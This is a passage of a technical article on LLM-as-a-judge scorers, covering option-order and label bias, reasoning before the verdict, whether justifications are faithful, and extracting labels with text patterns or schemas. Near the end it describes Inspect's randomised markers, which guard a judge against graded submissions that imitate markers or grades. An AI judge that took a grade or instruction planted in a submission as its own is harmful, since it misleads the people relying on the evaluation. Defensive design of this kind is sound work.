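| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

Most of the changes were small. Reversing the list moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points, or about 1.2 points counting only the scores that changed.

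The table also overstates the bias, because judges can change some scores between identical runs even at temperature 0, and the study didn't run the default prompt twice to measure this. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* includes repeat runs on the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 changed 10.8% of its scores when the prompt stayed the same and 15.0% when the rubric's numbers were reversed. GPT-4o mini changed 5.8% and 30.0%. Reversing the numbers therefore accounted for about 4 percentage points of the changes for GPT-5.4 and 24 for the older GPT-4o mini.

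Changing the option order or labels doesn't necessarily make the scores worse. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench was 0.567 with the default prompt, 0.584 with the reversed list, 0.563 with letters and 0.595 with a random order. Li, Dou and colleagues advise against a random order because it hurt most of the other judges. They recommend trying a descending list or letter grades, which is worth testing, but the gains are too small and uneven to make it a rule.

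The same study also tested reference answers with scores attached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote extra references meant to deserve 1, 2, 3 or 4. With one of these in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the submission a similar score. A reference worth 5 didn't have this effect, and it gave the best or nearly the best agreement with people. It changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores, but not all of that change is bias, since a good reference answer gives the judge new information about the task. If the prompt for an A/B/C scorer includes only one sample answer, that answer should therefore be an A.

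Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, isolated the effect of position. Six open-weight judges graded each submission under ten orders of a 1 to 5 rubric. Each score kept its description and appeared twice in each position, so a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the score listed first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position (27.8%) over the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

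Most of these judges were less biased with three or five options than with two or nine. On a two-point rubric, the reported bias of Gemma 3 27B works out to roughly a 59/41 split between the two positions. On a three-point rubric, it would be about 37% for one end and 30% for the other, if the middle is unaffected. A yes-or-no scorer therefore needs checking for this bias as much as an A/B/C scorer does.

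Telling the judges to ignore the order or changing the temperature had almost no effect on the bias. Giving them two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several scores. One criterion's average score varied by 0.80 points on the five-point scale depending on its position in the list, which is a good reason to grade each criterion in a separate call.

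### Whether "A" means more than "first"

"A" is also a school grade, and a judge's training data includes many texts in which it means excellent. This matches the categories in the helpfulness scorer but not those in the five-category factuality set, where E stands for a harmless difference and usually earns full credit. C is the worst grade in the helpfulness scorer but stands for "correct" in Inspect.

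Such clashes plausibly cause errors, but the evidence is indirect. Li, Dou and colleagues made A the best grade, as schools do, and did not test A as the worst. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the numbering, but this also changed the order of the descriptions, so the effect could come from position, the meaning of the numbers or both.

Descriptive labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" avoid the clash and don't require the judge to match each letter to its meaning. The nearest test, in *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026), put an identical dash before every option in multiple-choice exams and asked 13 open models to write out the chosen answer. The variance in accuracy across option orders was about a third of that with letters, and accuracy fell only slightly. That supports words over letters, though exam answers are longer and more distinctive than "correct", and a model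 may also favour one of two common words. None of these studies compares descriptive words with letters in a judge.

Nowak and colleagues also found that models copy patterns from the examples in a prompt. They made questions from random words and put the "correct" option in the same position in the examples and the test question. Some models scored above 95%, where guessing would give 25%. Graded samples in a judge prompt shouldn't all have the same label.

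Words are a better default than letters for a new scorer, because they make the judge's replies easier to read and can't conflict with school grades, where A is best. If a developer keeps letters, A should be the best category.

### Averaging over the six orders

With the original loose descriptions, the password answer from earlier falls between B and C. Suppose the judge leans slightly toward B but is also biased toward the last option, so it switches to C whenever C comes last. Each letter keeps its description and score when the options are reordered.

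| Order in the prompt | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (default) | C | 0 |
| A, C, B | B | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | C | 0 |
| B, C, A | B | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | B | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | B | 0.5 |

The average is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 0.33, while the default order alone gives 0. A majority vote gives B, which maps to 0.5. The average reflects how close the judge is to the boundary, and the vote returns a category that a person can check.

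Running all six orders takes six calls per submission, so 1,000 submissions take 6,000 calls. Running just the original order and its reverse takes two calls per submission, and in the example it gives (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. But B stays in the middle both times, so reversal can't cancel a preference for or against the middle place. Three rotations (A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B) put each category in each place once. In the example they give 0.33, the same as all six orders, with half as many calls.

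Reordering the options this way doesn't cancel a preference for the letter itself, because each letter stays with its description. To balance both position and letter, the developer can leave A, B and C in place and rotate the descriptions under them. That also takes three calls, but the scorer must then look up the score by description, because "A" will sometimes mean "not helpful". If the labels are words, there are no letters to balance.

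The benefit of averaging over different option orders depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues compared averages over ten different orders with averages over ten runs in one order. Averages over different orders agreed clearly better with people in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never clearly worse. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the gain over a single run, while averaging over ten runs in the same order gave 8%. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones.

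*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* found weaker support for the two-call version. Averaging one run with normal numbering and one with reversed numbering was sometimes better than averaging two normal runs, but it was not clearly better than both two normal runs and two reversed runs in any of 20 combinations. Some of the apparent benefit of reversal may therefore come from a second reading or from a numbering that happens to suit the judge.

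A developer can find out whether averaging is worthwhile by running a hundred or so submissions through the three rotations. This needs no human grades, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows. If the judge always chooses the same category for a submission, its three choices land once in each place. Any unevenness in the totals must come from the submissions whose category changes. With K places, the share of all choices that land in place r is

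f(r) = (1 − F) / K + F × g(r)

where F is the share of submissions whose category changes with the order and g(r) is the share of their choices that land in place r. If 20% of the submissions change and 60% of their choices land in last place, the last place gets 0.8 / 3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 38.7% of all choices instead of 33.3%. The total looks only slightly uneven, although one submission in five has an unstable grade. The developer should therefore look at F as well as the totals.

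If F is small, one fixed order is enough. If it is large and the budget allows only one call per submission, the developer can draw a random order for each submission without making extra calls. Individual grades will still depend on the order, but much of the position bias will average out. To compare two versions of a chatbot, the developer should use the same order for both answers to a question.

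## Reasoning before the choice

Scorer templates usually tell the judge to reason before it picks a category. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives two common reasons for this: explanations help people understand and trust a grade, and they bring it closer to the grade a person would give. Developers also hope that reasoning will make the judge grade the same case consistently. These claims need separate tests, because a judge can be consistently wrong and can justify a wrong grade persuasively.

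### What the order of the reply changes

Because a judge writes from left to right, only reasoning that comes before the label can affect it. In that order, the overall probability of a label is

P(label) = sum over all r of P(r) × P(label after r)

Here r is one chain of thought that the judge might write. A single run produces one r, then picks a label using the probabilities given that r. When the judge writes the label before any reasoning, the label's probability depends only on the prompt.

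Asking for the reasons before the score, rather than after, can change the score a lot. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues that contained faults such as repetition and contradiction. The mean score was 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, although the reasons were similar. The experiment didn't test which order gives more accurate scores, and since the dialogues were faulty, the higher scores aren't obviously better.

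A developer can make the judge write its reasons first by requiring a structured reply, such as {"reasons": "...", "choice": "B"}. Software that enforces this format allows only tokens that fit it at each point, so the judge must finish the "reasons" field before starting "choice". *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a system that returns a score and its reasons together in this kind of format, but the reasons field must come before the score for the judge to write its reasons first.

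A reply with an empty "reasons" field may still satisfy the format, so the prompt should say what the reasoning must cover. JSON, the usual format for such replies, also attaches no meaning to the order of fields. A tool that sorts them alphabetically would put "choice" before "reasons", and the scorer would still read the label without an error. Checking one raw reply shows which field came first.

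### Accuracy

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how reasoning affects a judge's scores. The judges were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which its developers specialised for judging. The researchers tested them on 2,985 pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human raters agreed. In each pair, one answer was known to be better.

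In the format closest to an A/B/C scorer, the judge saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 9, either directly or after a brief explanation. The researchers compared the scores of the two answers in each pair, once using the most likely score and once using the expected score. A judge received one point if the better answer scored higher, half a point for a tie and zero if it scored lower. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench.

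| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, without | Expected score, with reasoning | Expected score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

The expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered four judges, three formats and five sets of questions, each with and without reasoning. Ties explain much of the difference. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the expected scores were 72% accurate on those pairs.

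Judges did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 scoring comparisons that used the expected score. This count includes a second format, in which the judge scored both answers in one prompt. The comparisons reuse the same judges and answers, so they are weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments.

On average, dropping the reasoning raised RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points with the expected score but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. Most A/B/C scorers read only a letter, which is like using the most likely score. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four judges, lost 1.1 points without reasoning when the researchers used its most likely score. The evidence for dropping the reasoning is therefore strong for small judges whose probabilities the developer can read, but weak for a large judge that returns only a letter.

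Reasoning hurts the expected score because it concentrates the label probabilities. On a scale converted to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original scale. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, almost all the probability goes to the score that follows from it, so averaging over the scores adds little.

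The judge's uncertainty can still be there, in the choice of argument:

total variance = average variance within a chain + variance between the averages of different chains

Suppose half of the chains that a judge might write about the password answer lead firmly to A and the other half firmly to B. After any one chain the judge looks certain, because the variance within the chain is zero. But over many runs, the scores would split evenly between 1 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Wang and colleagues had each judge write a single chain, taking the most likely token at every step, so their figures include only the variance within a chain. They didn't try averaging over several chains, which would also include the variance between chains. High confidence after reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a second run would give the same grade.

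When the judge picked the better of two answers without scoring them, reasoning usually helped. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%. Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the shorter prompt seems to have broken this judge. GPT-4o was the exception on RewardBench, where its accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% without reasoning. Reasoning had a drawback in comparisons too, since it made severe position bias more common.

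Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per format, and a better one might have changed the result. Their measure also checks only whether the judge puts two answers in the right order, so a judge that gives an 8 and a 7 to answers that deserve a 3 and a 2 gets full marks. OpenAI's 2024 cookbook, which looked at the grades themselves, also found that reasoning made a GPT-4o rating about three points worse, though only on false answers.

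In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) give a small piece of evidence on reasoning before scoring. They needed grades for hundreds of thousands of short texts, mostly on whether a text mentioned a given concept, read fluently and followed an instruction. Their judge, the open model OLMo 2 32B, gave each text a 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The prompts they started from asked for an explanation and then a score. When they reversed the order, the scores agreed better with human ones. They could also stop the judge as soon as it had written the score, which shortened each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. Since the judge then never wrote the explanation, they were in practice comparing reasoning with no reasoning.

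They report this in a sentence and give no agreement figures for the original order, so the size of the gain is unknown. For the order they kept, Cohen's kappa with credit for near misses was 0.78 for the presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. The last figure is low mainly because people gave a 1 and the judge a 2 in 176 cases, mostly for texts that elaborated on an instruction without carrying it out, such as a definition of "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief". The judge's instructions explicitly reserve a 1 for such texts. Reasoning first might have helped, since the judge could have checked the text against this exception, but Macocco and colleagues don't break their comparison down by criterion.

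### Consistency

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of consistency that needs no human grades. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers to a question twice, once in each order, and the pair counts as unstable if the two verdicts don't match. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version, so the differences between them are small.

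In the main test, 13 judges explained each verdict before giving it. Feng and colleagues then repeated the test, prompting for the verdict alone. The table shows the share of unstable pairs for six of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
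| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy version. On the hard version, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. The largest drops in consistency were in weaker judges, such as Llama 3.1 8B on the easy version and Qwen3 30B on the hard one.

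The results only partly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker judges need the explanation while top models can do without it. DeepSeek V3, their example of a top model, had the third-highest share of unstable pairs on the hard version when it explained its choices. GPT-4o mini had the second-highest share, and it also improved without explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, but it reasons internally before it replies, so the shorter prompt probably removed only the visible part of its reasoning.

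Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer would be almost perfectly consistent. Feng and colleagues found that, across the 13 judges, the less consistent ones also made more errors against known labels, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on one benchmark. But this compares different models, so it doesn't show that changing the prompt to make one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

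The type of reasoning may matter more than the amount. Longer reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with adjustable reasoning, only slightly more consistent. Having a judge write a rubric once per question and reuse it for every pair reduced the instability by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues think judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. An A/B/C scorer with well-described categories already has a fixed standard, so it may gain less from free-form reasoning than a judge that has to write its own.

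Two other studies tested internal reasoning, which a model produces before its visible reply. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested small Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With reasoning switched on, the models were more accurate. They were also about 6% more consistent when the researchers tried to bias them, for example by changing the order of the answers or telling the judge what the majority thought. Adding rubrics, examples or reference answers to the prompt generally didn't make the non-reasoning versions as accurate.

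*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models on moral questions rather than on grading text. Reasoning barely changed how much the models agreed with one another (0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement). It made three of the models less likely to change a verdict when the researchers varied the demographic details of a case, and none more likely. For a scorer that must treat similar customers alike, this consistency is a better argument for reasoning than the agreement figures.

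### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues and SAGE both found that small judges did better with reasoning when they compared pairs of answers. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Without reasoning, it picked the better answer less often in Wang and colleagues' study and contradicted itself more often in SAGE. Wang and colleagues also found that small judges were more accurate without reasoning when they scored answers, but this doesn't contradict SAGE, whose judges compared pairs.

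Comparing two texts is harder for a judge than grading one. The judge has to assess both texts, keep the assessments separate and weigh them against each other before it writes the first token of the verdict. Writing the assessments down makes this easier. Wang and colleagues found that having a small judge score both answers in the same prompt recovered much of the performance it lost without reasoning, presumably because the scores work as notes. A/B/C scorers grade one submission at a time, so the findings on single scores apply to them more directly than those on comparisons.

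Whether reasoning helps also depends on how the scorer uses the judge's output. If the scorer uses the label probabilities, reasoning removes information from them. If it uses only the chosen letter, it discards that information with or without reasoning, so any improvement in the judge's thinking is a net gain.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on the task. It helps when writing lets the judge work out something it couldn't work out while reading. For example, a judge applying the criterion "contains every step and no wrong ones" benefits from listing the steps and checking each one. Judging whether a sentence reads fluently is closer to forming a single impression, and writing a paragraph about it can lead the judge away from that impression to a different grade. This fits the experience of Macocco and colleagues, whose criteria were mostly of this simpler kind.

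The pattern has exceptions. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 13 small judges with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a verdict, and again with 8,192 tokens to allow reasoning. Eight judged mathematics better without reasoning, and eight judged general tasks better with it. A split of eight to five is weak evidence by itself, because 13 coin tosses give eight or more heads 29% of the time. However, *SLMJury* also reports that the effect of reasoning changed direction between domains within the same judge, which suggests that it depends on the task rather than the strength of the model.

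### Judges that reason by default

Many judges in use in late 2026 reason internally before they write anything the developer sees. Putting the "choice" field first in the output therefore no longer stops such a judge from reasoning before it chooses. To test a judge without reasoning, the developer has to switch reasoning off in the model's settings, if the provider allows it. Otherwise, the developer mainly has to decide how much reasoning to pay for.

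More reasoning often doesn't make a judge more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared lower reasoning effort with the default in their ten reasoning models. When the models marked answers correct or incorrect, effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency, and a few models were slightly more accurate with less effort. The choice of model mattered more. Two judges differed in accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 12.7 points on ambiguous items. However, the judges were given the right answer, so they had less to work out.

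Grading mathematical proofs is harder, and the effect of more reasoning there depended on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting, using about 2,400 reasoning tokens each, and again at its high setting, using about 10,400. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the reference grades 84.0% of the time in both runs. Ten verdicts changed, five for the better and five for the worse, while the cost per proof rose from 3.5 cents to 14.3 cents. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. A judge may need a certain amount of reasoning for a given task and gain little from more, in which case Gemini's default may already have been enough.

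*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, similarly found that judges from the GPT-5.6 family generally did better with more reasoning, but sometimes did better with none than with a little. The researchers suggest that a small reasoning budget may cut the model off before it finishes. More reasoning also made two of the models worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, apparently because their judgments became too optimistic. Within this family, a smaller model at high effort was often better value. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra at maximum effort slightly outperformed the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less.

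Reasoning doesn't fix every error. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied how four models, three of them versions of Claude, weigh sources of information. With reasoning on or off, a source with a dubious method had almost no influence on the models, but a source with dubious numbers had about as much as a sound one. The models seem to have responded to the style of a proper method without checking the figures. A judge that doesn't check the figures won't catch such an error by writing more reasoning. Telling it to recalculate them in the category description seems more promising.

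Results from one provider don't transfer easily to another. In the study of moral judgments, "thinking mode" meant an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude and 2,639 for Qwen3.5. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) shows that even within the Qwen3 family, the gain from choosing the better mode for each case shrinks as the models grow, because larger ones already judge well without reasoning. It recommends judging without reasoning, which is cheaper, wherever both modes would reach the same verdict. The developer can estimate how often they agree by judging a sample of submissions in both modes.

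Some developers show the judge the reasoning of the model it is grading, which is separate from any reasoning the judge writes itself. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested the effect of this on judging answers to factual questions by the small model Qwen3 8B, only 23.2% of which were correct. When Qwen3 8B judged its own answers, it passed 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to find mistakes, so the share it passed fell from 43.0% to 18.8%. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also failed more of the correct answers, and it became less accurate on questions that required combining several facts. Even strong judges passed more wrong answers when the reasoning came from a more capable model, DeepSeek V3.1. It is safer to remove the reasoning from the submission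 unless the scorer is meant to grade it.

### Whether the justification explains the label

A justification is *faithful* if it names what actually led the judge to its label. A developer who reads "the last step is missing" next to a B will want to add that step, but adding it only helps if the missing step is why the answer got a B.

Explanations written after the label are the least trustworthy. If the judge gives the password answer a 30% chance of an A and the software happens to pick A, the judge will explain why the answer is very helpful, even though it gave B a higher probability. Wang and colleagues note that such an explanation reflects the chosen label and ignores the others. They suggest generating a separate rationale for each possible label, which would at least show the developer the reasons for B.

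Reasoning written before the label can influence it but may not. The judge may lean toward a label from the start and write reasoning that supports it. In the GPT-4 experiment with the dialogues, similar reasons accompanied mean scores of 5.34 and 3.26, so a reader given only the reasons could hardly have told which score went with them.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed a more direct test. A judge compares two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences from the text. The summaries stay the same while the researchers change the labels attached to them:

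- no labels at all
- correct labels for which system wrote which summary
- swapped labels
- an impressive badge that carries no information
- swapped labels, followed by the correct ones

A judge that relies on the summaries should give the same verdict and much the same explanation every time. The most telling cases are those in which the verdict stays the same with swapped labels but the explanation changes. Tapwal and colleagues measure the change by converting each explanation to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating

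drift = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

where x and y are the vectors for the two explanations and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The drift is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. They also check whether the new explanation moves toward the language typical of the false label, for instance by praising an extracted summary as fluent because its label names a language model. If it does, the label has shaped the explanation, whatever the text of the explanation claims.

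On a set of 1,000 summaries, they found substantial shifts of this kind with both the source labels and the meaningless badge. Anyone who repeats the test should also run the same prompt twice, because explanations vary in wording even when nothing has changed. The test can expose unfaithful explanations but can't confirm faithful ones, since a judge that writes the same stock phrases every time would pass with a drift of zero.

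A judge that reasons through a list of criteria before deciding can still choose its evidence to suit a verdict it already favours. To address this, Tapwal and colleagues propose that the judge first write a short note for each criterion, quoting the passages that support it. The software then locks the notes, and the judge must score from them alone. This method made verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to the labels.

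An A/B/C scorer can do the same with two calls. The first call reads the submission and writes the notes without being given the categories, and the second gets the notes and the categories but not the submission. The label then has to come from the notes, so a developer can read everything about the submission that the second call used. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, because the second call can't recover anything important that the notes leave out.

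A check that takes less work is possible on an existing scorer if the developer can supply the start of the judge's reply. Tapwal and colleagues mention earlier tests of this kind, which measure how early a model's answer is fixed. In one version, the developer cuts the written reasoning off after the first sentence, asks for the label and compares it with the label given after the full text. If the two almost always match, the later sentences have little effect on the label. Another version edits the reasoning, for example by changing "the last step is missing" to "all the steps are there", and checks whether the label changes from B to A. Both tests are less informative for a judge that reasons internally, because the hidden reasoning may have settled the label before the first visible word. If so, the "reasons" field is closer to an explanation after the fact, even though it comes before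 "choice".

An unfaithful justification can still be useful. If the judge writes that a step is missing, the developer can check the submission for it, whatever made the judge choose B. When a justification cites rules that aren't in the prompt, the category description is often vague. But a plausible justification isn't evidence that the grade is right, and a person who checks grades should choose a grade before reading the judge's reasons.

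## Extracting the choice from the judge's reply

A judge that reasons before it chooses writes a paragraph, but the scorer needs a single label to look up in the table of choice scores. The scorer can search the reply for a text pattern, or it can make the judge fill in a form and read the label from one of the form's fields. Braintrust switched its autoevals library from a pattern to a form in version 0.0.23, and the code change shows how both methods work and fail.

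### From "Answer=X" to a function call

Before the change, the prompt told the judge to reason step by step, print its choice on a separate line and then repeat it at the end as "Answer=X". The code looked for "Answer=", took the rest of that line and, if there were several matches, used the last. If the judge wrote "Answer=A would be too generous" halfway through and ended with "Answer=B", the code recorded B.

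Small differences in punctuation made the code score clear choices of B as 0 instead of 0.5. The pattern didn't match "Answer: B" at all, and although it matched "Answer=B.", the code then looked up "B." with the full stop included, and the table has no entry for that.

After the change, the judge had to call a function named "select_choice". In a function call, the model replies with values for named fields instead of prose. This function had a "reasons" field followed by a "choice" field, and the code read the label directly from "choice".

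This removed the search, but some failures remained. The "choice" field accepted any text, because only the prompt listed the allowed labels, so a judge could still write "B (somewhat helpful)" and the submission would score 0. The new version also limited replies to 512 tokens by default, whereas the old one set no limit for judges that reasoned. If a judge reached the limit before completing the form, the code couldn't read it, and the submission also scored 0.

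### Mistakes in text patterns

Many scorers still use text patterns to extract the choice, and a small mistake in one can ruin a whole run. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 label a small model's answers to trivia questions. Their code checked whether the verdict contained "CORRECT", which also matches "INCORRECT", so their first run produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT. They knew this was impossible because they had already read transcripts with wrong answers.

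Matching whole words fixes this and should be standard when the labels are words. Letter labels have a similar problem because "a" is also an English word, so a search of the whole reply will find it in almost every paragraph. If the judge puts a fixed marker such as "Answer=" before its choice, the code can look for the letter right after the marker.

Some replies leave out the marker. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, tested ways to match such replies to answer options. Their simplest method splits each option into words and picks the option with the largest share of its words in the reply. If nothing matches or two options tie, it returns "none". On about 2,000 hand-labelled replies, this method was more accurate overall than small language models trained for the job on more than 35,000 examples.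 The replies were answers to questionnaires and exams, not verdicts, but code that reads verdicts should also have a "none" result, and record a failure instead of guessing when a judge names two labels and doesn't settle on one.

### What a fixed list of labels guarantees

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the form the judge must fill in. It can restrict "choice" to a fixed list, such as A, B and C, which the autoevals function didn't do. Some providers enforce the schema as the model writes. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe the rule, which amounts to

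p′(token) = p(token) / (sum of p over the allowed tokens)

for an allowed token, meaning one that fits the schema at that point, and 0 for any other. Provided the reply is complete, it must then contain a valid label. "B.", "B or C" and "Answer: B" are all impossible.

The label can still be wrong, and the schema can hide that the judge had no good answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a schema fixes the shape of a reply but not its intent. Suppose that, without the schema, the judge would begin "I can't tell" with probability 0.60 and otherwise choose A (0.04), B (0.16) or C (0.20). The schema rules out "I can't tell" and divides the other three probabilities by 0.40, giving 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The judge now answers C half the time, and the scorer records it as an ordinary C. Adding a "cannot assess" label to the list would let the judge report that it can't tell.

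Schemas make verdicts easier to extract. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked judges to compare two answers and end with A, B or tie. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict, against almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Gemini's failed replies had reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict, apparently because the model kept repeating itself. A schema that required an explanation and then one of the three labels nearly eliminated the failures.

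It isn't clear why, since a model can repeat itself inside an explanation field too. Ayyagari suspects that the schema also steers the model away from the loop. The test gave Gemini the smallest reasoning budget it accepts, so the 24% is not typical of Gemini.

Judges can also follow a format reliably without enforcement. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a judge made 486,620 grading calls, and at least 99.99% of its replies were valid JSON. Weaker or older judges tend to add text around the JSON. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that most models included the requested JSON in their replies, but only a few returned the JSON alone. The code should look for the JSON inside the reply before reporting a failure.

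### Whether a forced format makes judgments worse

There is little direct evidence from judges. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had judges grade an AI agent's plans for using software tools, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria. They then compared the grades with those of a rule-based program. When Qwen3 32B graded plans by Llama 3.3 70B, a structured JSON prompt brought its grades 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the program's than a free-form prompt did. With another judge and another model's plans, the gain was 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but the structured prompt did 0.8 points worse on hard ones. The structured prompt also included a rubric for each criterion, which may account for the gains.

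Most of the other evidence comes from models that solve problems, and the results depend heavily on the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four models on hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with free text (89.3%) and JSON (88.7%), but GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% with free text to 34.3% with JSON. In a separate comparison, forcing GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call cut its accuracy from 60% to 10%, because it filled in the fields without reasoning first. This is a good argument for having a "reasons" field in "select_choice".

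Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% in Fan's test, yet Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model on competition mathematics. The length of Fan's form probably explains much of the difference. It asked for an analysis of the problem, the known values, an approach and verified steps, more than the two fields an A/B/C scorer needs, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing it.

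Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format lowered accuracy in all six open-weight models they tested, but hardly at all in most of the recent closed ones. In the open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found instead that enforcement caused most of the loss in three open models. The loss from enforcement was 1.2 points with Qwen3 8B but 25.3 with Llama 3.1 8B. Either step may therefore make a small judge less accurate.

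Format constraints may do less harm when a model chooses a label than when it solves a problem. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite 2024 research in which such constraints tended to hurt open-ended reasoning but left classification unaffected or improved it. Grading is partly classification, but a judge that has to check a calculation is also solving a problem.

For a strong current judge, a short schema that puts the reasons before the choice is a sensible default. A small open model may do better if it reasons in plain text and a second call converts its conclusion to the schema. In Fan's experiment, reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Models that reason internally already work this way, as long as the schema applies only to the visible reply.

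### Inspect's precautions

UK AISI's Inspect uses a text pattern by default to find the grade, and takes the last match in the reply, such as "GRADE: C". The pattern allows for bold type, brackets, and an equals sign instead of the colon, but does not match words like "downgrade:".

A submission may contain text that looks like a grade, and the judge may quote it. Taking the last match helps because the judge's own grade should come after anything it quotes. Inspect also surrounds the question, the submission and the criterion with markers that include a random eight-character code. The prompt tells the judge to treat any marker without the code as part of the surrounding text. Inspect generates the code after the evaluated model has written its answer, so the answer can't contain it.

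The code makes the prompt slightly different on every request, so Inspect can't reuse saved replies, and grading the same answers again may not reproduce the original grades exactly. The code protects a custom prompt only if the developer adds it to the prompt's markers.

### When there is no readable label

An unreadable reply is a failure of the judge and gives little evidence about the submission. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect normally counts an answer as incorrect if the evaluated model gives it in the wrong format, but leaves the submission unscored if the judge's reply contains no grade. Inspect doesn't ask the judge again. It excludes the case from the mean and keeps the reply for review.

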